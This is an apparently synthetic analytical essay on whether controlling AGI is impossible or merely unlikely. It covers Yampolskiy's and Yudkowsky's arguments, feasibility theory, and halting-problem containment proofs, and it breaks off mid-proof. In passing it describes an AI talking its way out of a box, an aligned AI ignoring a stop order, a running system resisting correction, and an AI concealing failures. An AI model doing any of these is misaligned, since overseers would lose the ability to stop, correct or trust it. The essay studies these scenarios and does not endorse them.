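# Is controlling AGI impossible or only unlikely to succeed?

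## What it means to say that AGI can or cannot be controlled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds them. People who doubt that humans could control such systems hold one of two views. Some think control is impossible, in the way that a mathematician can prove something impossible. Others think it is possible in principle but worry that people may not manage it in time with the resources they have. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that control is impossible and complained that nobody had shown the problem to be solvable even in principle.

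The claim that controlling AGI is impossible requires different evidence from the claim that it is unlikely to succeed. A proof of impossibility would reduce the chance of success to zero, but no number of failed attempts would prove that control is impossible. Evidence can't count for or against the claim that "AGI cannot be controlled" until we specify what control is, how strictly "cannot" is meant, whose efforts are in question, and how much failure is tolerable.

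### Control, alignment and containment

Control here means people's ability to keep a system's behaviour within limits they set, and to correct or stop it. Containment means preventing a system from harming the outside world, whatever its goals. Alignment means making a system's own goals fit what people want, so that it behaves well even without restraint.

Yampolskiy makes the same distinction between the available methods. Capability control covers restricted environments, off-switches and tripwires, while motivational control covers attempts to design a system that does not want to do harm. He reports general agreement that capability control can only be a temporary measure. He quotes Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who explain that containing a far more intelligent system that is trying to escape may be nearly impossible, but that its designers have the advantage of choosing what it will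 try to do.

Containment and alignment are not quite the same as control. An aligned system might do everything its users would want on reflection and still ignore an order to stop that it judged mistaken. A contained system might be harmless only because nobody can use it. A claim about control must therefore also cover usefulness, as Yampolskiy does when he asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. His question requires safety, control and benefit together, and a proof that people cannot have all three at once would not show that they must go without control.

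Before settling on that wording, he collected more than thirty earlier definitions, which do not agree. One requires only that AIs not do "nasty things". Another requires that systems of any degree of intelligence remain strictly under human control, and a third that the machine achieve what people would have wished for after long thought. A machine could meet the third definition while openly violating the second.

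Yampolskiy has a good example of how much hangs on this. A passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under *implicit* control it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder.
- Under *aligned* control it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom, and drives on to the next rest stop.
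- Under *delegated* control it does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it believes that the passenger could do with a workout.

Whether this car is controllable depends on what control means. If it means being able to set limits and stop the system, explicit control qualifies, and Yampolskiy notes that assistants such as Siri already offered it when he wrote. Implicit control also qualifies, with a short delay. Aligned control is a borderline case because it depends on whether the car would stop after a second, firmer order. Delegated control fails, even if the passenger benefits. But defining control by good outcomes could reverse the ranking, since a car under explicit control may kill its passenger by obeying literally, while one that drives its passenger to the gym will not.

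Yampolskiy draws a stronger conclusion, that no arrangement provides both control and safety. He argues that human control is unsafe because the people in charge may give contradictory or malicious orders, and that if a machine is in charge, people are not. This argument works only if "safe" means safe from the people giving the orders as well as from the machine. By that standard, nobody controls an ordinary car either. The argument also overlooks arrangements that divide authority between people and the machine, such as a car that obeys every order to stop but refuses an order to drive into a crowd.

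Whether AGI can be controlled depends as much on which system is meant as on how control is defined. Yampolskiy analyses what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that anyone who can control that can control any easier system. That is right, but if such a superintelligence is uncontrollable, it does not follow that a human-level AGI is too. He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is controllable in every sense. He also claims that technical progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case, but this is a forecast about people and needs its own evidence.

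Controlling one system is also different from controlling all of them. One of the arguments that Yampolskiy reprints is a "theorem" that the *global* control problem has no solution. Suppose someone has proved that an AI program is safe. Someone else then extracts the code, removes the safety properties and distributes the resulting uncontrolled AI so widely that nobody can recall it. The reasoning is fair if we assume a person able and willing to do this, but it starts from a program that is safe, so it hardly counts against the possibility of making one.

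### How strong is the "cannot"?

Even with the definition fixed, "cannot" has several senses, some stronger than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, admitted to calling things impossible when he merely saw no way to do them. Political philosophers distinguish similar senses because critics often call reforms impossible, and several of the examples below are theirs. The list runs from the strongest sense to the weakest.

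1. It contradicts logic. A law that gives every citizen more than the average national income is the example in Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*. No amount of wealth or cleverness would help.
2. It contradicts physical law. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, mention levitating to the moon.
3. It is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers the yes-or-no question correctly for every input in finite time. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that this holds for the question whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Plenty of particular equations are easy all the same: x² = 9 has such a solution and x² = 2 has none.
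4. It is intractable: solvable in principle, at a cost that grows too fast to pay on large cases. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three discs take seven. Sixty-four discs, at one move a second, take about 585 billion years, though a child could learn the method.
5. It is beyond present technology. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, gives the cases of space flight in the early twentieth century and of eradicating a disease for which no vaccine exists yet.
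6. It is not achievable in the time available. One person could pick every grape in Lawford-Smith's vineyard, given long enough, but the grapes will rot first.
7. It is achievable, and nobody will do it. Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on the morning of his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going.

The list is ordered by how much each sense of "cannot" rules out, not by how certain it is, since undecidability is a theorem and as certain as anything on the list. A contradiction with logic or physics rules out the thing itself. Undecidability rules out a general method and intractability rules out an efficient one, but both leave particular cases open. A lack of technology or time rules something out only by a certain date. The lazy father's case is not really a "cannot" at all, though people often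 call it one in conversation.

Most confusion comes from treating a weaker claim on the list as a stronger one. "No one knows how to do this" is about present technology, but people who have spent years failing can easily come to treat it as a claim about logic. Someone who hears of a genuine theorem may make the opposite mistake and dismiss it as an engineering difficulty, like flight before the Wright brothers.

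### Four claims and what follows from them

The subject of the sentence shifts as easily as its verb. At least four claims go about under the heading of uncontrollability:

- *The existence claim*: no controllable AGI could exist.
- *The verification claim*: nobody could establish of any AGI that it is controllable.
- *The means claim*: people cannot build a controllable AGI with the means they have or will have by some date.
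- *The forecast*: people will not build one by that date.

The existence claim is the strongest, and the other three follow from it. If no controllable AGI could exist, nobody could truthfully certify one, and nobody could or would build one. The existence claim is also the most open to refutation, since it covers every possible design and a single controllable AGI would disprove it.

The means claim entails the forecast, because if people cannot control AGI by a given date, they will not control it by then. It does not entail the existence claim. In 1900, for example, nobody could build a spacecraft, even though spacecraft were possible. The forecast does not entail any of the other claims. It could come true because control was impossible, because it was too hard for the people involved, or because they spent the money on something else.

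| If this is true | Existence claim | Verification claim | Means claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | – | follows | follows | follows |
| Verification claim | does not follow | – | does not follow | does not follow |
| Means claim | does not follow | does not follow | – | follows |
| Forecast | does not follow | does not follow | does not follow | – |

The verification claim differs from the others because an AGI might be controllable even if no one could establish that it was, just as a mushroom may be edible even if the people who find it can't tell. The claim therefore leaves open that controllable AGIs exist, and even that people will build one by luck, but it rules out building one knowingly. For anyone deciding whether to switch a system on, that may be nearly as bad as control being impossible.

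People regularly confuse the verification claim with a weaker one, that no single method can check every AGI. Undecidability results, such as Rice's theorem about the behaviour of computer programs, take this weaker form. Even if the weaker claim is true, people may be able to check some AGIs, perhaps ones that engineers have built to be checkable. Both claims also leave open how sure a person must be before a system counts as verified. That standard matters because being unable to get good evidence about a system is much worse than being unable to get a proof.

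### Feasibility

The existence claim is about what could exist, and the verification claim is about what anyone could know. The means claim is about particular people with particular resources, and the most useful tool for assessing it comes from political philosophy. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) treats feasibility as a relation between agents, their actions, the outcomes they pursue and the historical setting. It proposes a categorical test, which an option passes only if it is compatible with every hard constraint, and a comparative test, which ranks options by how likely the agents are to succeed if they try, given the soft constraints.

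Hard constraints rule an option out. In Lawford-Smith's fuller account, some are timeless, such as the laws of logic and of nature, while others apply only for now or only to particular people. The absolute limit of a builder's budget is a hard constraint on this year's project. A person who speaks only one language cannot hold a conversation in another, though she could enrol in a class today. Soft constraints, which are usually economic, institutional or cultural, make success less likely without ruling it out. Lawford-Smith's example is socialist reform in a capitalist economy, which is unlikely to succeed but doesn't violate any law of nature.

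The philosopher David Wiens doubts that the distinction between hard and soft limits is a good one. He argues that money, institutions and human motivation are also finite, so they too set hard limits. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that both kinds of limit can occur in one domain. No state can spend an infinite sum, which is a hard limit, but the obstacles to a better American health-care system are political culture and vested interests, which persuasion and bargaining could shift. This reply seems right, and it also applies to AI development. A developer has a finite supply of researchers at any given moment, but people can try to make its board less impatient.

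Brennan and Southwood propose that a thing is feasible when there is a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". They include trying because two simpler definitions fail. If feasible meant merely possible, it would be feasible for someone with no medical knowledge to perform delicate brain surgery, because nothing in logic or physics prevents his hands from making the right movements. If feasible meant likely, a lazy father's trip to the hockey game would be infeasible just because his laziness makes it unlikely, which is absurd. Their definition counts the trip as feasible but not the surgery.

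Lawford-Smith turns the idea into two formulas. Write P(O | A) for the probability of an outcome O if an agent takes action A. Then O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some available action makes P(O | A) greater than zero. Its *degree* of feasibility is P(O | A) for the best available action. The chance that a window will break is the chance given that I throw a brick at it, and my option of merely staring at the glass does not drag the figure down. For AGI, then:

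feasibility of control = P(success | the agents try)

The bar in the formula means that we suppose these agents make their best attempt and ask what would happen. The result may differ from how actual attempts have gone, because those who made them may have been unusually able or had an unusually easy case. The formula has no single value until someone specifies the agents, the means and the date.

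Whether controlling AGI is feasible depends partly on who is trying to control it. Lawford-Smith counts individuals and organised groups as agents, but not a crowd with no way of making decisions together, and "humanity" is for most purposes such a crowd. She also treats other people's motivation as a soft constraint but leaves out the agent's own. Suppose that one AI company wants to proceed carefully and its rivals do not. The rivals' haste lowers that company's odds of success. For an alliance of all the companies with a common decision procedure, the same haste is part of the agent's own motivation and is not counted. So control could be barely feasible for each company and quite feasible for the alliance, even if everyone agrees about the technology. Whether the companies can form such an alliance is a separate question. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, warns that even when each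 member of a group can do her part, it can remain open whether the members can work together.

Hamlin points out that actions that draw on the same means may each be feasible but not feasible together. For example, a company might feasibly build AGI first, or build AGI that people can control, but not do both with the same staff in the same two years. Feasibility also depends on the date. Southwood's example is that Australia could more feasibly close its offshore centres for asylum-seekers this year than this week.

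### Unwilling and unable

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, gives the fullest defence of leaving an agent's own motivation out of the question of what the agent can do. Some readers will object that knowing an attempt to control AGI would succeed is little use if companies and governments will never seriously make one. On Estlund's account, a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. Some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Others may have to plan around this, but the men are still able to attend, and their aversion does not excuse them. Estlund holds that even people who cannot bring themselves to be willing are still able in this sense.

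Estlund's definition is stricter than bare possibility in another way. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but nobody has the *ability* to, because trying harder does not help. A one-in-fifty-two chance satisfies Lawford-Smith's yes-or-no formula but not Estlund's definition. If an AGI project had those odds of keeping AGI under control, the claim that control is impossible would be false, but the odds would give nobody a reason to go ahead.

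The objection to this formula is that some obstacles stop people from trying. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* argues that an analysis that assumes an attempt cannot account for whatever prevents it. In an example from Southwood's survey, the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot even try to save a drowning man. He would easily succeed if he tried, so the formula counts the rescue as feasible, which seems wrong to many people. Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, still maintains that being unable to bring oneself to act does not entail being unable to act.

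For AGI there is no need to decide who is right about the word, provided that the two quantities stay apart. The overall chance of success is

P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try) + P(not try) × P(success | not try)

Suppose that nobody can control AGI without a serious effort. If that effort would succeed with probability 0.6, but the chance that anyone makes it is only 0.1, the chance of control is 6 per cent. The chance is also 6 per cent if the effort is certain to be made but has a 0.06 probability of success. Diplomats and legislators are needed in the first case, and researchers in the second.

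### How much failure is tolerable

The word "success" still needs a definition, and Yampolskiy's is the strictest. He writes that people can at best hope for safer AI, never completely safe AI, and that where the survival of humanity is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety".

A proof that people cannot prevent every serious AGI failure for ever may be correct and still have no bearing on whether they can limit such failures to an average of one in a million years. As a simplified example, if a system has a constant chance p of failing seriously in any year, independently of other years, its chance of getting through n years without a serious failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, the chance of at least one serious failure is about 0.01 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a million years, and it approaches certainty as n grows without limit. This system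 meets the one-in-a-million-years target but is bound to miss the target of zero failures, as is any system whose yearly risk stays at a fixed level above zero.

Yampolskiy insists on zero risk because extinction cannot be averaged out or put right afterwards. That is a strong reason to tolerate very little risk, but not obviously a reason to tolerate none, since people already live with a small yearly chance that an asteroid will end the species. It is at least as tempting to make the opposite mistake and relax the tolerance until it looks attainable. Estlund's *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) argues that a standard of justice may be correct even if no society has much chance of ever meeting it, and the same could be true of a standard of safety. The level of risk people ought to accept may be lower than the lowest level they can achieve.

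A tolerated failure rate also needs a unit, such as failures per year for each system or for all systems together. If each system has one serious failure in a million years on average, a thousand such systems running independently will have one every thousand years on average, with nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one within a century.

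## The disagreement over whether the question is one of proof or of degree

Pessimists disagree with each other, as well as with optimists, about whether to insist on zero risk. Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect people to lose control of a superintelligence if anyone builds one soon. Yampolskiy expects this because he thinks a controllable superintelligence can't exist, whereas Yudkowsky thinks one could exist but that nobody will work out how to build it in time.

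### Two uses of "impossible"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, distinguished two uses of the word "impossible". The first means that someone has proved from stated axioms that a thing can't happen. The second, which he admitted was his own, means only "I can't see any way to do that".

Perpetual motion is an example of the first use. *On Doing the Impossible* explains that people understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them makes a perpetual motion machine. A person who doesn't understand a field also finds no solutions, but the reason is their own ignorance. Yudkowsky's own example was "Friendly AI", his term for a benevolent superintelligence. He first ignored the problem as obviously impossible, but after working on it he thought it merely extremely difficult, though the problem had not changed.

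The same mistake can make people too confident of control. Some told Yudkowsky that they couldn't imagine any words that would persuade them to let an AI out of an isolated computer. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) describes how he tested this by playing the AI against volunteers who would win money if they kept him in. He persuaded the first two to let him out, then one of three who played for larger stakes. Five games with a human playing the AI are weak evidence about superintelligence, and the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. But for the three who let him out, failing to imagine a persuasive argument had been poor evidence that none existed.

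In the same essay he wrote that Friendly AI is "not truly impossible", though it might be beyond human ability. He declined to estimate the probability of success because it depended too much on his own choices and on things he didn't know.

In a 2006 message that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky described two forms a real proof of impossibility could take. The first would show that no AI can modify itself, or copy itself onto new hardware, with knowably stable goals and a low limit on the total chance of failure over many rounds. The second would show that nobody can knowably tie an AI's decisions to the results its programmers intended, again with a low limit on the chance of failure.

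Both versions ask for a *low* total chance of failure, not for none. That makes a difference even over an unlimited future. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI rewrites itself again and again. The first rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting its goals, and each later rewrite has half the chance of the one before. The total chance of failure, however long this goes on, is at most

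1/1000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/1000

If the risk of failure never fell, failure would be certain in the long run. A proof of the kind Yudkowsky describes would have to show that no design lets the risk fall fast enough to avoid this. The question can therefore be one of both proof and degree, since a theorem can be about a degree.

### Pessimism without a proof

By 2022 Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic, but not because he had found such a theorem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of difficulties published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit he co-founded, he wrote that none of them would be impossible for ordinary human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He doubted that people would solve them in time and on the first critical try, meaning the first attempt with an AI powerful enough that failure is fatal.

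Yudkowsky illustrates this with the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through an S-shaped function called a sigmoid. Researchers later popularised the ReLU, a simpler function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Yudkowsky suspects that alignment also has simple solutions that work, but that people won't have found them by the time they face the critical try.

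The chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success (again an invented figure), a single attempt would probably fail, but a hundred attempts would have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Someone can therefore be nearly certain both that a problem is solvable and that people will fail to solve it. In a 2016 talk that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky made much the same point, saying he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure.

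Yudkowsky also doubts that people will make the effort. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes his April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". The second half of that sentence is about how likely people are to try hard, and a mathematical proof would have no bearing on that.

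The central claim of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is limited to the means people have now, though the book sounds more absolute than any of this. In a sentence quoted by segyges in *counting arguments and ai*, he and Soares write that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The claim does not cover a project with better techniques or a better understanding.

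Critics have tended to overlook the conditions in the book's central sentence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone, and asks for extraordinary evidence. The sentence doesn't say that anyone will build a superintelligence. But Reason is right that the book treats the deaths as inevitable, because the sentence allows no chance of survival once the conditions hold. Certainty of that kind would require a proof, and nobody has a theory of current techniques from which to derive one. The support has to come from evidence about how such systems behave, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book doesn't supply it.

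Their title also calls the claim unfalsifiable, which is only partly fair. The claim would be false if someone built a superintelligence with present techniques and people survived. But nobody should run that test to settle an argument, so both sides have to reason from weaker systems.

### Yampolskiy's thesis and his standard

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's two uses of "impossible" and says he is concerned with the first. He concludes that the search for a safe superintelligence will fail because no such design exists. This is the existence claim, at least for superintelligence.

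His wording is sometimes weaker. His abstract and that of the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, say that advanced AI can't be "fully" controlled. Most people could accept that, since nobody fully controls a dog or a power station. His stronger claim that no safe design exists depends on his premise that partial safety doesn't count where extinction is possible.

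Yampolskiy's main proof has the same gap. It concerns an explicitly controlled AI, one that carries out orders literally, which is given the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. Yampolskiy compares this to the self-referring sentence in Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic contains truths it can't prove. Even if the paradox is sound, it shows only that no system can obey every order that can be put into words, which is also true of a well-trained soldier. An AI that replied "that order contradicts itself" and went on obeying orders to stop would still be under control in the ordinary sense, so the paradox rules out control only if control means perfect obedience.

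For his milder kinds of control, in which the AI interprets an order sensibly, he describes a trade-off rather than deriving a contradiction. He says that as an AI becomes more capable, its autonomy grows and people's control over it shrinks. But he allows that people could find a balance by giving up some capability, and that such a system could be "very beneficial" while posing a limited risk. To anyone who accepts a small risk, that sounds like a partial solution to the control problem, and whether the risk would be small enough is a matter of degree.

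In interviews, Yampolskiy puts the case differently. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast. In his, Yampolskiy compares permanent control to perpetual motion. It would need a "perpetual safety machine", like the most complex software ever written running without a single bug for a hundred years or more. The models supplied a premise he had left unstated, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Because that premise describes past failures, it better supports a forecast that control will fail than a proof that it must.

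The comparison also needs a counterpart to the conservation of energy, the physical law that rules out perpetual motion machines of every design. The best candidate among the results Yampolskiy collects is the law of requisite variety, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Under this law, a regulator can hold a system steady only if its range of possible responses is wide enough for the disturbances it meets. Ashby likened his law to the conservation of energy, but he expected it to help engineers, as the older law had. The conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion but allows engines. Ashby's law likewise sets a requirement for controllers, and Yampolskiy still has to show that no controller of a superintelligence could meet it.

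Another of his arguments doesn't depend on zero risk. He argues that whatever controls a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is, so people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could control the first one, another to control that, and so on. This would be a serious obstacle if the controller did have to be as intelligent, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A schoolchild can multiply two numbers to confirm a factorisation that took a computer months. Perhaps nothing similar works for a superintelligence's plans, but that needs a separate argument.

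He also claims that people have almost no chance of building a safe AGI by luck, because safe designs, if any exist, are a tiny minority of the possible ones. But most possible bridge designs would collapse too, and engineers build working bridges because they don't choose designs at random. This objection leaves only his complaint that most AI projects devote no resources to avoiding side effects. If so, their choice of design is closer to random than it should be, though more spending on safety could correct this.

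Some papers still claim outright proof. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), a preprint, claims a theorem that leaves "no computational escape routes". It concludes that automated safety checks are impossible and that research into the inner workings of AI systems is self-defeating. A universal approximator is a system that can imitate practically any function as closely as one likes. But polynomials are universal approximators too, since some polynomial will match any continuous curve over a fixed interval as closely as one likes, and nobody considers them dangerous. The danger must therefore come from the theorem's other assumptions, and a reader would have to check whether any real AI system satisfies them.

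### When the obstacle is only practical

In 2023, people debated online whether one such argument was a proof. Its defender argued that machines able to maintain themselves need physical conditions in which people can't live, and that natural selection among the machines' parts will create those conditions, whatever goals the builders intended.

His main critic accepted that the pressure was real but not that it was irresistible. Parents teach children to use a toilet, and most Hindus in India refuse to eat cattle, though they easily could. Designers might give an AI a similar reluctance to pollute, and a society of AIs might maintain it for generations. Whether this would work depends on the minds and the world in question, and he thought it easy to describe simple imaginary worlds in which it does. At best, he said, the considerations showed that the problem was unsolvable in practice.

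The defender objected that people and cows share a biology that machines lack. He added that any system can sense and correct only a small part of its effects on the world, while selection works on all of them. The first objection is fair and weakens the analogies. The second doesn't prove that control is impossible, because correcting a small part may be enough. A thermostat senses only a room's temperature and still keeps the room warm. A proof would have to show that the part an AI can correct is always too small.

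He also argued that even if he was wrong on this point, practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That seems right for any decision about the next few years, but the distinction matters for later ones. If control is impossible, a ban should be permanent and money spent on control research is wasted. If people merely can't do it yet, a ban should last until research makes control possible.

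Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI risk, doubts that a proof that control is impossible would change much. It would rest on assumptions about things like superintelligence, which critics could dismiss as science fiction. He imagines a chief executive assuring a senator that the proof's assumptions don't apply to the company's product. He thinks whether control is possible is largely irrelevant until someone has achieved it. He compares AGI to a nuclear chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere unless contained, and argues that people shouldn't start one before they know how to contain it.

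Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, is more hopeful about proofs. He thinks a finding of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous AI, since nobody wants an unaligned system. This assumes developers would believe the finding, which von Wendt doubts. A proof would persuade those who already accept its assumptions, who may not include the people building AI.

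Other participants in the 2023 debate said they weren't seeking control. They expected people to lose control of a superintelligence and wanted to make sure the results would still be good. The defender answered that alignment also needs control, because an aligned AI must keep observing its effects, comparing them with its goals and correcting them. But that is the AI's control over its own effects, not people's control over the AI. A proof that people can't control a superintelligence therefore wouldn't count against alignment. Only a proof that no system can keep its own effects within safe bounds would count against both.

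Still, *Position* (2026) argues that people need control as well as alignment, so that they can halt or redirect a system that behaves unsafely despite its alignment. The paper grants that control mechanisms can fail in new ways, and that somebody has to decide who may override a system. Anyone who relies on alignment alone has to get it right the first time, which worries Yudkowsky.

### Optimists of degree

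People who expect control to succeed rarely claim to have a proof either. Yampolskiy criticizes them for offering only opinions or, at best, probabilities. But a claim about likelihood doesn't need a proof, and some of them give reasons for theirs.

Tobias Baumann expects advanced AIs to share their operators' goals, at least in a narrow sense. He thinks people will spend heavily on alignment once they see that it is a serious problem. Like Everitt and Hutter, he assumes that designers can choose an AI's goals, and he thinks only one of many approaches has to work. He also sees alignment as an engineering problem in which no agent is working against the solution. This last reason is the weakest, because it holds while an AI is being designed, but a badly aligned system that was already running might resist correction.

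Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. He considers solving the safety problem well enough to move forward "feasible but not easy". He expects commercial pressure to help, because if one household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, the whole industry would be out of business. But this pressure has limits, since customers can't punish a failure that kills them or one that an AI conceals until it is too late.

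Christiano is optimistic because clean algorithmic problems, he says, are usually either solved or proved impossible within ten years, so early failures reveal little about how hard a problem is. There are famous exceptions. Mathematicians have been asking since 1971 whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and they still don't know. Christiano adds that if the clean versions of alignment proved impossible, the remaining work would be messier but might well be a long list of fairly easy tasks. This is more a hope than a finding, but it shows how someone could accept a proof that the clean versions are impossible and still be optimistic about alignment.

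Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, bases his argument on AI developing gradually. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and that people will have AI assistants to screen out manipulative AIs much as filters screen out spam. Comparing his reasoning with Yampolskiy's, they found that both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures.

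The disagreement over standards depends in large part on whether people could recover from a failure of control, which no theorem establishes. If they could, partial safety would be worth having, because people could repair each failure and try again. Yampolskiy's refusal to settle for partial safety is much easier to understand if a single failure would leave no chance to recover.

### The burden of proof

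According to Yampolskiy, computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they put effort into solving it. He therefore places the burden of proof on those who say that control is possible, and says they should ideally give a constructive proof, one that produces a working method.

Requiring a working method of control before research begins is too strict, because the research is meant to produce that method. Engineers seldom have even proof that their goal is possible before they start. The first people to build aeroplanes had no proof that a powered machine could carry a person until they flew one.

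The rule makes more sense for building AGI than for studying how to control it. A researcher who looks for a method and fails has wasted some money, but a company that builds a superintelligence and fails to control it may kill everyone. Drug regulators similarly require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it, but not before studying it in a laboratory. For that approval they require good evidence, not a mathematical proof.

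Yampolskiy also thinks that the lack of any proof of solvability "speaks loudly" about the danger. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people have looked for a proof, and he reports that he couldn't find a single academic publication devoted to whether the control problem is solvable. If hardly anyone had worked on the question, the lack of a proof is weak evidence either way.

Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on those who claim that control is impossible. In a passage that Yampolskiy himself quotes, Yudkowsky calls it an enormously strong statement to say that something can't be done, because the statement covers every approach anyone will ever think of and a single counterexample refutes it. He adds that the claim that Friendly AI is theoretically impossible even covers human minds, some of which are nice and wish they were nicer.

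This is a good reply to someone who can't see any way to do it. It is weaker against a proof, because a proof starts from something all the approaches have in common and doesn't need to examine them one at a time, just as physicists didn't need to examine every perpetual motion machine. The example of nice people refutes the claim that no mind can be friendly, but nice people are not superintelligent, can't rewrite their own minds, and are not under anyone's control. And if the verification claim is true, a counterexample could exist without anyone being able to identify it.

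Yampolskiy's standard makes a counterexample even harder to produce. An AI that had behaved perfectly for fifty years would not meet the standard, because it might fail in the fifty-first. He quotes his own earlier claim that every security system eventually fails, and that anyone whose system hasn't failed should "just wait longer". On those terms, no success can count against the thesis, though every failure supports it. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies a period and a tolerable risk. If someone said that no AGI could run for a century with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure, a single design with good enough evidence behind it would prove them wrong.

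## Proofs from computability theory

The best-known attempts to prove that people can't control a superintelligence come from computability theory, which studies what questions a computer program can answer. These are proofs in Yudkowsky's first sense of "impossible". Mathematicians settled the theorems behind them decades ago, and the dispute is about what they apply to. Nearly all of the proofs show that no program that checks other programs for safety can be right every time.

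### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run for ever, such as one that keeps adding one to a number. For some programs, nobody knows which will happen. One example goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have long suspected that no such number exists (this is Goldbach's conjecture), but without a proof they can't be sure that the program would run for ever.

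The halting problem is to write a single program that, given any program and any input, reports correctly and in a finite time whether that program would stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. Suppose somebody did, and called it Halts. Another program, Contrary, could then take the code of any program and use Halts to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite of what Halts reports, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". If Contrary is given its own code, whatever Halts reports about it will be false, so Halts cannot be correct in every case.

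*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halts to a library catalogue that records whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up her own book, then retires if the catalogue predicts a sequel and writes one if it doesn't. The catalogue therefore can't be right about her book, though it may be right about others.

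In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same holds for almost any question about what programs do. His theorem covers every property that depends on a program's behaviour rather than on how it is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It covers whether a program ever prints the letter X, for example, but not whether the program is under a hundred lines long, which another program can easily check. The proof uses a trick that recurs throughout this subject. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T with its output switched off and then prints an X. The new program prints an X exactly when T stops, so a method that could always predict whether a program prints an X would also solve the halting problem.

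Like Matiyasevich's result about equations, both theorems allow a checker that is right about millions of cases and answers "don't know" about the rest. They also don't apply to a single yes-or-no question. If one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no", one of them answers "Is this AI safe?" correctly, though people may not know which. So the safety of one particular AI can't be undecidable in the technical sense, however hard it is to find out.

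In a single case, the right answer may have no proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that, for any sound set of axioms that covers arithmetic and that a computer can list, there is a program that runs forever even though the axioms don't prove that it does. Similarly, an AI might be safe even though a given set of axioms doesn't prove it. That would be a reason to choose another design, but not to think that every design has the same defect.

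### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied these ideas to AI. The argument first circulated in a 2016 preprint of the same name, and the 2021 version appeared after peer review in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The proof models a superintelligence as a machine that runs a program R, takes in the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to the result. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that people could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language, which is far more than anyone can do now.

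1. Suppose that someone has written Harm(R, D), which takes any program R and any input D and always reports correctly whether running R on D would harm people.
2. A second program, Control(R, D), acts as a guard. It blocks R if Harm reports danger and lets R run otherwise.
3. Take any program T and any input I, and build a program called HaltHarm(T, I). It runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time to do so.
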